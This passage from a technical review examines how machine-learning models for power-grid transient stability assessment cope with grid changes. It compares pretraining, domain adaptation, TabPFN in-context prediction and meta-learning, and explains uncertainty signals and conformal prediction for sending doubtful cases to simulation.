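For two of the other grids, the researchers also converted the predicted trajectories into stability labels. Each test had 300 operating conditions, of which 90 were unstable. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of errors:

| Method | Missed, 68 buses | False alarms, 68 buses | Missed, 118 buses | False alarms, 118 buses |
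|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no data from the new grid | 27 | 33 | 28 | 38 |
| Pretrained model, 10% of the new grid's data | 4 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Pretrained model, all of the new grid's data | 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Classical energy method | 21 | 54 | 29 | 38 |

Without data from the new grid, the model was 80% and 78% accurate, while labeling every case "stable" would have been 70% accurate. It missed about 30% of the unstable cases. By contrast, almost all of the unified representation's errors on its unfamiliar grid were false alarms. Engineers cannot assume that a model will tend to raise false alarms rather than miss unstable cases under conditions it was not trained on.

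The energy method needs no training data, and it did about as well as the pretrained model on the 118-bus grid. On the 68-bus grid, it caught more instabilities but raised more false alarms.

A small amount of local data made a large difference. For the 68-bus grid, 10% of the training data was 960 generator curves. That is as many as 60 simulations produce, though the curves may have come from more simulations because the researchers sampled them individually. Pretraining clearly helped the model learn from so little data, but how much it helped is harder to judge. On the 39-bus grid, GPT-2 without its pretrained parameters had an error of 18 or more, over a hundred times higher than with them. However, a much smaller transformer with no pretraining had an error of only 0.360, so much of the difference may come from training an oversized network on too little data.

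### Energy as an input

Engineers can help a model handle a shift in operating conditions by using physics to calculate an input that moves with the security boundary. One example is the energy margin from the equal-area criterion, which is the energy the grid can absorb after the fault minus the energy the rotor gained during the fault.

For the single generator at a load of 1.0 with a 0.2-second fault, the margin is +0.45 when the inertia constant H is 5 seconds and −0.78 when H is 2.5 seconds. The rule "stable if the margin is positive" is correct in both cases, so the change in inertia no longer causes concept shift.

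On a grid with many machines, the margin is only approximate. The classical energy method in the table above was 75% accurate on the 68-bus grid and 78% on the 118-bus grid. A learned model could combine such a margin with other inputs and correct some of its errors, but it would learn the correction from training data, so the correction could fail on a new grid. Calculating the margin also requires the current topology and inertia, so the margin will be wrong if the database still lists a generator that has shut down.

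### Why a physics penalty gives no guarantee

Training a physics-informed network penalizes predictions that violate the swing equation. Engineers can apply this penalty at loads or fault durations they have not simulated, so the method is a promising remedy for covariate shift.

A low penalty shows only that the curve nearly satisfies the equation at the points checked. Suppose that a quantity x starts at zero and should never change, so the equation is dx/dt = 0, and the computer checks the slope every 0.1 seconds. Now consider the curve

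x(t) = t − (0.1/2π) sin(20πt)

The curve's slope is 1 − cos(20πt), which is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 seconds and so on. The slope is checked only at these times, so the penalty is also zero. But the curve climbs between the checks, and after one second it has reached 1 instead of 0.

Neural networks usually produce smoother curves than this, and more points make such an error less likely, but no finite number of points can rule it out. The same is true between the sampled loads or fault durations. Outside the sampled range, the penalty does not constrain the network at all. A guarantee for every input in a range requires a mathematical proof about the trained network.

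Small violations also matter most near the security boundary. If the example generator, with a load of 1.0 and H of 5 seconds, almost comes to rest near the angle beyond which it cannot recover, a small deviation can grow about 40-fold in half a second under the swing equation. A tiny error in the predicted motion can therefore determine whether the rotor appears to swing back or lose synchronism. An average over all points can hide this problem because most points are away from the boundary.

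The swing equation used in training can be out of date. If the inertia constant H falls from 5 to 2.5 seconds, a neural network trained with the old value can still satisfy the old equation perfectly, but it predicts only half of the rotor's actual acceleration during a fault. Engineers can make H an input and place training points across its whole range, but they have to know in advance that H may change.

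Little direct evidence shows how well physics-informed networks perform when operating conditions shift. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* rates them as lacking all three kinds of universality but leaves them out of its numerical comparison. In a preliminary test, a related design performed about as well as an LSTM, which was far less accurate than the pretrained model. Suprême and colleagues point out that a controlled comparison of graph networks, physics-informed networks and a combination of the two needs data that most public data sets lack. Their own data set has the necessary detail, but its topology and inertia never change.

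### Using the current grid's equations

A model can also use the physics when it makes a prediction. For power flow calculations, *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* uses a neural network's output as a first guess. The software then checks how far the guess violates the power balance at each bus of the current grid and corrects it in four rounds. On a 70,000-bus grid absent from training, the correction reduced the average error in voltage angles from 13.8° to 0.11°.

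Unlike a training penalty, the correction uses the lines and loads of the grid in question, but it can still fail locally. On a 25,000-bus grid, the average error stayed the same after random line outages, but the largest error rose from 0.07° to 28.4°. In a few test cases, the outage had left one to three buses only weakly connected to the rest of the grid.

These results concern the steady state, where one set of equations describes the full solution. A transient stability prediction would need similar corrections at every moment of the rotors' motion, which would reintroduce some of the computation of a time-domain simulation.

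## Can a model be updated quickly when the grid changes?

On small test grids, researchers have restored most of a model's lost accuracy with less than an hour of new simulation and training. They generally still need some new labels, because unlabelled measurements do not show where the security boundary has moved. Methods differ in what they reuse from before the change, which affects how many new cases engineers have to simulate.

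### What each method changes

Retraining from scratch discards the old model. Fine-tuning starts from the old model's coefficients and continues training on new cases. Domain adaptation does the same but also changes the loss so that the network's internal features for old and new cases become more alike.

In meta-learning, engineers train a model in advance on several grid layouts to find starting coefficients that a few training steps can adapt to another layout. With in-context prediction, the model receives a table of labelled cases along with each new case, so engineers update the model by changing the table rather than the coefficients.

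| Method | What changes in the model | New labelled cases in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All coefficients, starting from random values | 8,600 |
| Fine-tuning | All or some coefficients, starting from the old values | 1,030 |
| Domain adaptation | Coefficients, with old and new features pulled together | 645 to 765 |
| Meta-learning | Coefficients, starting from values chosen for quick adjustment | 6 or 30 |
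| In-context prediction | Only the table of examples | 10 per contingency |

Only the first three numbers can be compared with each other. They come from *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (June 2026) and are the number of cases each method needed to reach 96% accuracy on the 39-bus grid after its topology changed. The numbers for meta-learning and in-context prediction come from different tasks, on which the models were less accurate.

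Fine-tuning can also start from a model trained on other grids. In *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation*, fine-tuning on 64 simulations of a new 48-generator grid gave about the same accuracy as training from scratch on 128. The model in *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* needed about 330 generator curves from a 189-bus version of Iceland's grid to match a smaller model trained on all 6,600. Both studies measured errors in predicted trajectories on an unfamiliar grid, so they provide only indirect evidence on updating a stability classifier after an outage.

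### A test of domain adaptation

The June 2026 study began with 17,000 simulated faults on the 39-bus grid. Loads ranged from 80% to 120% of their base level, and the faults lasted 5 to 20 cycles. A convolutional network assessed stability after each fault using half a second of bus voltages, starting just before the fault and summarised as 29 features at 50 moments. After training on 13,000 cases, it classified 98.23% of the other 4,000 correctly. Older methods, such as decision trees and support vector machines, scored between 93% and 96%.

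The researchers then disconnected bus 4 and its three lines, and the network's accuracy fell to 88.87%. When they instead raised all loads to 130% of the base level and rescheduled the generators, it fell to 89.51%.

The network missed 1.7% of unstable cases on the original grid, but 9.2% after the loss of the bus and 10.5% at the higher load.

With 800 labelled cases from the new conditions, domain adaptation raised accuracy to 97.75% for the missing bus and 97.86% for the higher load. Another 100 cases raised these figures to 98.13% and 98.23%, about as high as on the original grid.

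### How the method aligns old and new cases

Domain adaptation needs a number that measures how different two sets of cases are. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new)

The kernel k measures how similar two cases are. Each average covers all pairs of the kind in brackets. If the old and new cases have the same distribution, the three terms cancel out. If the two distributions are far apart, pairs within each set are much more similar than mixed pairs, and the result is large. Training changes the network's coefficients to make this result small for its internal features.

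The usual kernel is Gaussian:

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2σ²))

It falls to almost zero as the distance between the cases grows. The researchers found that severe disturbances produce extreme voltage features more often than a bell curve would predict. They therefore added a second kernel with a heavier tail, based on Student's t-distribution:

k(x, x′) = (1 + |x − x′|² / d)^(−(d+1)/2)

For two cases at a distance of 5, with σ and d both equal to 1, the Gaussian kernel gives 0.000004 and the Student kernel gives 0.04. Moving such distant cases slightly closer hardly changes the Gaussian value, so a Gaussian kernel alone would do little to pull them together during training. The Student value changes more. The final measure weights the Gaussian part at 52% and the Student part at 48%, with several widths of each.

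Two sets can match overall while new unstable cases lie among old stable ones. The method therefore also aligns the cases by class, comparing stable with stable and unstable with unstable. The full loss is

Loss = error on old cases + error on new cases + λ · (overall mismatch + w · mismatch by class)

The weight w rises from 0 towards 1 during training. A separate normalisation step spreads information more evenly across the features, so the model depends less on a few features that may shift.

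### How much the alignment adds

The researchers gave several other methods the same 800 new cases from the grid with the missing bus.

| Training | Accuracy on the changed grid |
|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 88.87% |
| From scratch, new cases only | 93.26% |
| Reuse of old cases alongside new ones | 95.12% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.36% |
| Fine-tuning combined with reuse of old cases | 96.10% |
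| Six other domain adaptation methods | 96.32% to 97.29% |
| Full method | 97.75% |

Most of the recovery did not depend on alignment. Training on the new labels alone, without anything from the old model, gained 4.4 percentage points. Combining fine-tuning with old cases gained 7.2, and the full method gained 8.9.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time. Accuracy was 97.53% without the normalisation step, 97.38% without the Student kernel, 97.35% without the Gaussian kernel, 97.24% without alignment by class and 97.14% without overall alignment. Compared with the full method, these results represent 4 to 11 more errors in 1,800 test cases, so chance could account for some of the differences.

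The share of unstable cases stayed between 44% and 47% in every data set, before and after each change. A more stressed grid, with a larger share of unstable cases, would be a harder test for overall alignment. If the features had exactly the same distribution before and after the change, the network would predict the same share of unstable cases both times. If the true share rose from 46% to 70%, the network's error rates on the old and new cases would then add up to at least 24%. New labels and alignment by class should reduce this problem, but the study did not test by how much.

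### Larger grids and the time an update takes

The study repeated the test on a 162-bus grid with three elements out of service and on the Nordic test system with two out. The Nordic system has 23 generators and is a modified version of the Swedish and Nordic grid. Both updates used 1,000 new labelled cases.

| Grid | Accuracy before the change | Old model after the change | Adapted model | Unstable cases missed by the old model | Missed by the adapted model |
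|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, one bus lost | 98.23% | 88.87% | 97.75% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| 162 buses | 98.60% | 83.93% | 98.48% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Nordic system | 98.02% | 81.91% | 97.80% | 21.7% | 2.2% |

On the Nordic system, the old model missed more than one in five unstable cases. The best competing domain adaptation method reached 97.81% accuracy on the 162-bus grid and 97.16% on the Nordic system. Updating the model therefore mattered much more than which of these methods was used.

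The new method took 41 minutes to reach 96% accuracy on the 39-bus grid, including 37 minutes to simulate 645 cases. Fine-tuning took 61 minutes, and retraining from scratch took more than eight hours.

The ranking could change with more processors, because simulations can run in parallel. Fine-tuning needs more simulations, but its training took 33 seconds, compared with 214 for the new method. If engineers spread the simulations over eight times as many processors, fine-tuning would finish slightly sooner. More processors would also be essential on a large grid, where 645 simulations at 56 seconds each would take about ten hours on a single processor.

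Choosing the new cases carefully, rather than at random as in the June 2026 study, could reduce this work. *Transient Stability Assessment Model and Its Updating Based on Dual-Tower Transformer* describes a scheme that selects key cases, labels them by simulation and then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper reports tests on grids with 39 and 140 buses.

### Forgetting old conditions

Training on new cases alone can make a model worse at the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting matters when old conditions return, for example when a line comes back from maintenance.

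In *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, fine-tuning steadily improved accuracy on the changed 39-bus grid but reduced it on the original one. Domain adaptation kept accuracy above 97.5% on both. The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used only new cases, while each batch of 200 cases for domain adaptation contained 170 old ones.

Keeping some old cases in the training data, known as replay, is a remedy in its own right. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) does this for a model that calculates power flows, using a random sample of old cases. It also applies elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing the coefficients that mattered most for the old cases:

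penalty = sum of Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a coefficient, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the old predictions depended on it.

*Instability Pattern-Guided Model Updating Method for Data-Driven Transient Stability Assessment* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a transformer model. The update corrects how the model handles particular patterns of instability, while another term in the loss preserves how it weights its inputs in other cases. Using a small set of representative old cases limits the computation needed. The researchers tested the method on the 39-bus grid and the East China Power Grid system.

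But preserving old knowledge can do harm if the inputs do not distinguish the old grid from the new one. In the earlier single-generator example, where load is the only input, engineers should discard the old labels that became wrong when the inertia halved. The model in the June 2026 study could handle both layouts of the 39-bus grid because its input included voltages measured during and after the fault, which differ between layouts.

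### Predicting from a table of examples

In their 2026 study of the 68-bus grid, Arowolo and colleagues used TabPFN, a transformer that its developers had trained on 100 million synthetic data sets. Its input is a table of labelled cases followed by cases without labels. From these it estimates the probability of each label, given the new case and the table:

P(label of the new case, given its inputs and all labelled rows)

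TabPFN needs no further training, although a computer has to load the table into memory. Large language models work similarly when a prompt contains a few solved examples.

The researchers described each operating condition with 272 numbers, four per bus. For each of the 22 contingencies, they gave TabPFN between 12 and 12,000 labelled conditions and tested it on 12,000 others. They compared it with six kinds of model that they trained and tuned on the same labelled conditions.

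| Labelled cases per contingency | Average result for TabPFN |
|---|---|
| 12 | Caught the largest share of unstable cases, about 3% more than the next best model |
| 120 | Macro F1 about 90%; caught 81% of unstable cases, compared with 79% for the next best model |
| 1,200 | Caught slightly fewer unstable cases than two of the trained models |
| 12,000 | Balanced accuracy 97.7%, compared with 97.8% for the best trained model; caught 96.4% of unstable cases, compared with 97.9% |

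TabPFN's advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. With 120 cases, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the stable and unstable classes) was about 5% higher than the closest competitor's, but it still missed almost one in five unstable cases. Even the smallest tables always contained at least one stable and one unstable case, which random simulations would not guarantee for a contingency that is almost always stable.

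One table can also cover several contingencies. With 1,200 cases for each of the 22 contingencies, a single TabPFN model detected 90% of unstable cases on average, compared with 76% for an older method that also covers many contingencies at once. For the contingency with only 1% unstable cases, TabPFN detected 59% of them, while the older method detected almost none.

TabPFN is slow for a learned model, though it still takes only 2.3 milliseconds per condition. With a table of 12,000 cases, it took 28 seconds to assess 12,000 conditions on a powerful graphics processor, while a decision tree took 0.003 seconds on an ordinary one.

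Table size is a more serious limit. This version of TabPFN accepts at most 100,000 rows and 2,000 inputs. At four inputs per bus, that covers at most 500 buses. The French transmission system has 1,886, so engineers would have to select or compress the inputs.

### New contingencies and electrical distance

To judge a contingency that is missing from the table, Arowolo and colleagues used the electrical-distance coordinates described earlier. The electrical distance between buses i and j is

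dᵢⱼ = |zᵢᵢ + zⱼⱼ − zᵢⱼ − zⱼᵢ|

The z values come from the network's impedance matrix, which relates the current injected at one bus to the voltage at another. If one line is the only connection between two buses, the distance between them is that line's impedance. Adding an identical line in parallel halves the distance.

The coordinates helped much less when the table contained no other fault at the same bus. TabPFN relies most on the rows that resemble the new case, and faults at the same bus often have similar outcomes. When a fault occurs at a new location, the closest rows come from other parts of the grid. Electrical distance does not describe the inertia or controls of nearby generators, so two buses with similar coordinates can have different security boundaries.

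Without any labels for the new contingency, adding the eight numbers that describe the effect of the disconnected line made the encoding perform worse than the original. With 10 labels, the modified encoding performed better, except when the fault was at a new location, where the two were about equal.

The table compares TabPFN, using the modified encoding and 10 new labels, with domain adaptation from a single known contingency.

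| Method | Balanced accuracy, familiar location | Unstable cases caught, familiar location | Balanced accuracy, new location | Unstable cases caught, new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN with 10 new labels | 87.3% | 83.6% | 80.0% | 78.2% |
| Adaptation from the electrically closest contingency | 82.7% | 78.1% | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| Adaptation from the best possible contingency | 87.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 79.6% |

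Operators could not use adaptation from the best possible contingency, because identifying that contingency requires labels for the new one. TabPFN almost matched this adaptation at familiar locations, but it had 10 labels from the new contingency and the domain adaptation models had none. The comparison therefore does not show that in-context prediction is better when both have the same information. TabPFN still missed 16% of unstable cases at familiar locations and 22% at new ones.

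The researchers suggest that 10 labels help because they show roughly how often the new contingency leads to instability. Ten labels would not work well for this when instability is rare. If 1% of conditions are unstable, 10 random simulations have a 90% chance of containing no unstable case.

These experiments added new contingencies to a grid whose layout before the fault stayed the same. If a line goes out of service or inertia falls, the labels for every contingency in the table may become wrong, and adding a few new rows might not correct them. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) explains that the labelled rows and the case to predict always come from the same distribution in TabPFN's pretraining. A table that mixes rows from before and after a change breaks this assumption, and the model can separate the old rows from the new ones only if some input reflects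 the change.

### Meta-learning on a small grid

Yamashita and Yu, in *Meta-Learning-based Power System Security Assessment under Topology Changes* (2026), tested meta-learning on three layouts of a 14-bus grid. Training repeatedly takes a few cases from one layout and makes a small trial update to the coefficients θ:

θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on those cases)

It then measures the loss at θ′ on other cases from the same layout and adjusts θ to reduce it. The aim is a starting point that improves within a few updates, even if it is not the best model for any one layout.

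The researchers trained a graph network on two layouts and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. An ordinary network had an average F1 score of 0.78 without labels from the third layout and 0.85 with 30 labels. A network trained with meta-learning reached 0.85 with 6 labels and 0.88 with 30.

The test concerned frequency stability. The network predicted which of six ranges the frequency would fall to after the loss of a generating unit, not whether the generators would stay synchronized. The labeled cases were also divided equally among the six ranges. Engineers learn a case's range only by simulating it, so they might have to simulate many more than six cases to find one in each range.

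### Updating before the next change

Engineers can update a model only after noticing that it no longer fits the grid. Control-room operators can usually see line outages, but not every outage calls for a new model. Besides using the hull-based warning measure for line outages, engineers can compare network layouts directly. Za'ter and colleagues score how much a new layout differs from those in the training data and update the model if the score exceeds 16, a threshold they chose from results on the 68-bus grid. The score reflects only the layout, so a change in inertia or in a converter's software would not trigger an update.

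*Combination with Continual Learning Update Scheme for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme for updating a model when its accuracy no longer meets requirements in a new situation. But measuring that accuracy requires labelled cases from the new situation, so engineers must run simulations to find out whether the model needs an update.

Producing labels for every contingency takes much more computation. Ten labels for each of 1,000 contingencies would require 10,000 simulations. At 56 seconds each, these would take 156 hours of processor time, or about an hour and a half on 100 processors if the work divides evenly.

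For pre-fault assessment, operators could use the simulations needed to update the model to check the grid directly instead. Ten simulations of a contingency would cover ten successive operating conditions, or five hours if operators assess the grid every 30 minutes. Updating the model would therefore reduce the number of simulations only if the new layout lasted longer than that. The reduction would come sooner if operators also used the model to compare many possible generation schedules.

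Many grid layouts are short-lived. In the Slovenian records described earlier, more than half of the combinations of line status appeared in only one hourly snapshot. Engineers can prepare for scheduled maintenance, but after an unplanned outage, the 41-minute update on the 39-bus grid would take longer than the 30 minutes between required assessments in North America.

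## Can a model recognise that its answer is unreliable?

Several methods can flag doubtful answers so that software sends those cases to simulation. They can catch cases close to the security boundary and inputs unlike the training data. But a method that looks only at the inputs cannot detect a change that leaves them the same, such as a loss of inertia that the measurements do not show. Conformal prediction adds a mathematical guarantee that holds as long as the grid stays close to the conditions engineers used to set up the method.

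### Why a wrong answer can look certain

Many classifiers calculate a score z from the inputs and convert it into a probability:

p(stable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and 6 gives 99.8%. The score usually grows with distance from the learned boundary, whether or not any training cases were nearby.

For example, the earlier straight-line model puts the load limit at 0.74 for an inertia constant H of 1.5 seconds, but the true limit is 0.66. If the model's score changes by 5 for every 0.1 of load, its score at a load of 0.68 is 3. It therefore gives a 95% probability of stability, although the generator would lose synchronism.

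Neural networks have the same weakness. Many are built from linear pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely beyond the training data. As an input moves farther from that data, the score usually keeps rising or falling and the probability approaches 0 or 1, so the inputs least like the training data can get the most confident answers.

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, even within its training range, when a condition it does not take as input changes. For example, a model with the same steepness and load as its only input, trained at an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds, gives a 99.8% probability of stability at a load of 1.0. If H falls to 2.5 seconds, the 0.2-second fault makes the generator unstable at that load, but the model still gives 99.8% because its input is unchanged.

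Engineers often summarise uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain a model's prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 when the model gives one class a probability of 50% and 0.06 when that probability is 99%. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight classification tasks on supply-chain data before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the tasks where the models failed worst, entropy fell, meaning the models became more certain as they went wrong. A rule that sends only high-entropy cases to simulation would have missed many of these errors.

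### Distance and reconstruction error

A more direct check measures how far a new case lies from the nearest training case. This needs no simulation, but the result depends on how the distance weights each input. A small change in the output of a generator close to the fault may affect stability more than a large change in a remote load. The convex-hull measure described earlier reduces this problem by comparing only the voltages that carry information about stability. Even so, the best warning signal can vary from grid to grid. In *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, no signal ranked first on both a synthetic and a real archive.

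Reconstruction error shows whether the inputs relate to each other as they did in the training data. It comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Suppose two voltages were always equal in the training data, so the network stores only their average. If a line outage pushes them to 1.05 and 0.95, the network rebuilds both as 1.00, and the error of 0.05 in each shows that their relationship has changed. But if both voltages fall to 0.80, far below anything in the training data, a simple autoencoder can rebuild them perfectly, so the error doesn't reveal the change.

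The method that Zheng and colleagues tested on the 39-bus grid uses reconstruction in training, but bases its alarm on how evenly operating conditions are spread over a space. A network turns each condition into a point whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Training spreads the points from a known safe period evenly over this space, while keeping the information needed to reproduce the grid's motion. The software then measures how far a batch of new points deviates from an even spread. If the deviation exceeds a calibrated threshold, it warns that the share of unstable cases may have passed a chosen limit. The warning applies to the whole batch, so operators would not know which individual answers to distrust.

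All of these signals depend only on the model's inputs. In the situation Arowolo and colleagues describe, the scenario changes but the measured state does not, so the signals stay the same and cannot reveal the change.

### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, they may place the boundary between stable and unstable cases differently, so disagreement is a sign that the answer may be unreliable.

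Disagreement helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data engineers collect, for example because cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A common measure of the epistemic part is

entropy of the average probability − average entropy of the individual probabilities

If every network gives a 50% probability of stability, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so the difference is zero. If half of the networks give 99% and the other half 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each network's entropy is only 0.06. The difference is then about 0.64, which shows that the networks disagree.

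Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that an answer is reliable if they all lack the same information. In the inertia example, every network trained on load alone at the old inertia would learn a limit close to 1.12, and all of them would be wrong after the inertia changed.

One example of too little disagreement comes from image recognition. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested methods that give a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single one. As the researchers distorted images of blood cells more strongly, accuracy fell significantly, but the ranges from existing methods widened only slightly.

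*DeepONet-Grid-UQ* (2022) compared two ways to put an uncertainty band around predicted post-fault trajectories. The first averages over an ensemble, which takes more time because the surrogate has to run once per member. The second trains a single network to output its own standard deviation, with almost no extra computation. But the single network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, so its band won't necessarily widen when the grid enters unfamiliar conditions.

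### Bayesian uncertainty on 44 topologies

A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over each of its coefficients instead of a single fixed value. Calculating these distributions exactly is usually too slow. Dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. It switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run, so repeated runs on the same case give different answers, much like the members of an ensemble.

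In *A Confidence-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used this idea to decide when a model needs an update. Their network started from an autoencoder and assessed 22 contingencies on the 68-bus grid. They simulated 12,000 operating conditions with loads up to 50% above or below nominal, and used 80% of the data for training. They then tested the network on 44 other topologies without retraining it.

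The full network had an average F1 score of 83.3% on the changed topologies, compared with 74.5% for a random forest and 67.8% for a decision tree. Dropout contributed little, raising the score of the same kind of network from 77.5% to 78.1%. Most of the remaining gain came from giving each contingency some units of its own.

The researchers treated an F1 score of 0.8 as acceptable, and 13 of the 44 topologies fell below it. Average uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, was 0.172 on these 13 and 0.154 on the other 31. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to single predictions with probabilities of about 95.9% and 96.4%. Uncertainty was therefore higher where the model performed worse, as it should be, but the difference is very small, and the researchers caution that the measure might not be sensitive enough for individual cases.

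They chose the warning threshold, 0.16, from experience with the same topologies, and it flagged 16 of them. At least three of those warnings were therefore unnecessary. The entropy of an average also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so it can rise because more conditions lie near the security boundary, even if the network has learned that boundary well.

A warning can still help in deciding which models not to update. When the researchers updated the network with only 30 labelled conditions per contingency, its F1 score fell on two topologies where it had already been good enough, from 0.92 to 0.84 on one and from 0.86 to 0.79 on the other.

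Zhang and colleagues estimate that selective updating saves 89% of the computing time, but they compare 30 conditions per contingency on 16 topologies with 100 on all 44. With the same number of conditions per contingency, the saving would be 64%.

### Simulating the doubtful cases

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University developed an index that estimates how credible each prediction is. Their method, described in *A Generic Scene-Dependent Credibility Evaluation Framework for Machine Learning-based Transient Stability Assessment* (2025), first calculates an upper bound on the variance of the model's error around the case in question. It then describes the possible outcomes with a modified bell curve and uses the entropy of that curve as the index, so a high value means a doubtful answer. The study reports 100% accuracy at a critical index value of 0.93. The method's usefulness to an operator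 also depends on how many cases exceed that value, because all of those need simulation.

A follow-up study, *Enhancing credibility of transient stability assessment under stochastic operation modes* (April 2026), used the index to improve the model. It looks for two kinds of doubtful case. Some lie outside the region the training data cover, as measured by a distance that compares both the values and the shapes of the grid's responses to faults. Others have a high index because they lie near the security boundary. Engineers simulate both kinds and fine-tune the model on the results.

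On a simplified model of a provincial grid, accuracy rose from 97.58% to 98.35%, and the reported additional time was 36.7%. In 10,000 cases, there would be 165 errors instead of 242, about a third fewer. The improvement came from new simulations and fine-tuning, so it shows that the index can select useful training cases, but not how many of the remaining 165 errors the index would flag.

The distance compares responses to faults, so it could detect a change in inertia that does not appear in pre-fault measurements. It could do this only after a fault has happened or engineers have simulated one.

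### Conformal prediction, step by step

Zhang and colleagues had to choose the threshold for their warning signal from experience. Conformal prediction provides a rule for setting a threshold for individual answers, based on the model's errors on cases with known answers. It works with any prediction algorithm, as Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. Suppose engineers have 99 such calibration cases and want the right answer to be included 90% of the time.

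1. They simulate the 99 cases, none of which the model saw in training, and record whether each is stable.
2. For each case, they calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, rounded up where necessary.
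4. For a new case, they calculate the score that each label would have if it were true. The prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the cut-off.
5. If the set contains one label, the operator uses it. If it contains both "stable" and "unstable", the case goes to simulation.

With a cut-off of 0.70, three new cases would turn out as follows:

| Model's probability of "stable" | Score for "stable" | Score for "unstable" | Prediction set | Action |
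|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | Stable | Accept |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Stable, unstable | Simulate |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | Unstable | Accept |

A cut-off of 0.70 implies a fairly poor classifier. With a better classifier and a cut-off of 0.20, no set could contain both labels, and the case with a 60% probability would get an empty set. An empty set should also lead to a simulation, because neither label fits well.

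The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 places, in which case the prediction set contains the true label. The promised coverage holds for any model, although a bad model's prediction sets contain both labels more often.

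Small calibration sets limit the coverage engineers can guarantee. For 99% coverage, the cut-off is the largest of the 99 scores. With only 50 cases, it would have to be the 51st score, which does not exist, so the cut-off is infinite and every prediction set contains both labels. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 cases, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

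The error rate among accepted answers can be higher than overall coverage suggests. Suppose coverage is 90%, 40% of the sets contain both labels, and none is empty. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors, 10% of cases, fall among the 60% of cases with a single label. One in six of these accepted answers is therefore wrong.

### How the guarantee fails

The rank argument breaks down when new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. A general limit on the damage uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. One such event is that the prediction set contains the true label. Once the cut-off is fixed, it follows that

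new coverage ≥ old coverage − total variation distance

The inertia example reaches this limit exactly. At an H of 5 seconds, the old model can achieve 100% coverage with single-label prediction sets. Halving H changes the label of 45% of the cases, so the total variation distance between the old and new labelled cases is 45%, and coverage falls to 55%.

As with the earlier bound on a model's error, operators cannot calculate this distance without new labels.

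In the supply-chain study, all eight tasks went through the same shift in time, yet the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Three standard tests, including the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier, detected the shift in every task, but their results hardly predicted the loss, with a correlation of at most 0.19. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* suggests instead looking at how heavily a model relies on its most important input, though eight tasks are too few to establish this as a rule for other fields.

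Coverage can also fall when only the proportions of different kinds of cases change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this for groups that differ in difficulty. Suppose the prediction sets cover 95% of easy faults and 70% of hard ones. If 20% of the faults are hard, overall coverage is 90%. If that share rises to 60%, coverage drops to 80%.

Even without any shift, a method can have high average coverage and still miss the dangerous cases. If 5% of cases are unstable, a method that always returns "stable" has 95% coverage and misses every instability. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) likewise notes that coverage can be too low in some regions of the input space even when overall coverage is correct.

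### Repairing the guarantee

Each repair handles a particular kind of change and needs different information:

| Method | What it can handle | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration by class | Rare instability, or a change in how common it is | Enough labelled unstable cases |
| Weighting | A new mix of inputs with the same rule | How much more or less common each input has become |
| Online recalibration | Unknown changes over time | The true answer soon after each prediction |
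| Auditing | Unknown changes, including a new rule | Simulations of randomly chosen current cases |

Calibration by class uses separate cut-offs for "stable" and "unstable". With 99 unstable calibration cases, engineers again take the 90th smallest score. At least 90% of new unstable cases should then have "unstable" in their prediction sets, so the model would call at most 10% of them "stable" without referring them to simulation. This remains true if instability becomes more common, provided the unstable cases keep the same characteristics.

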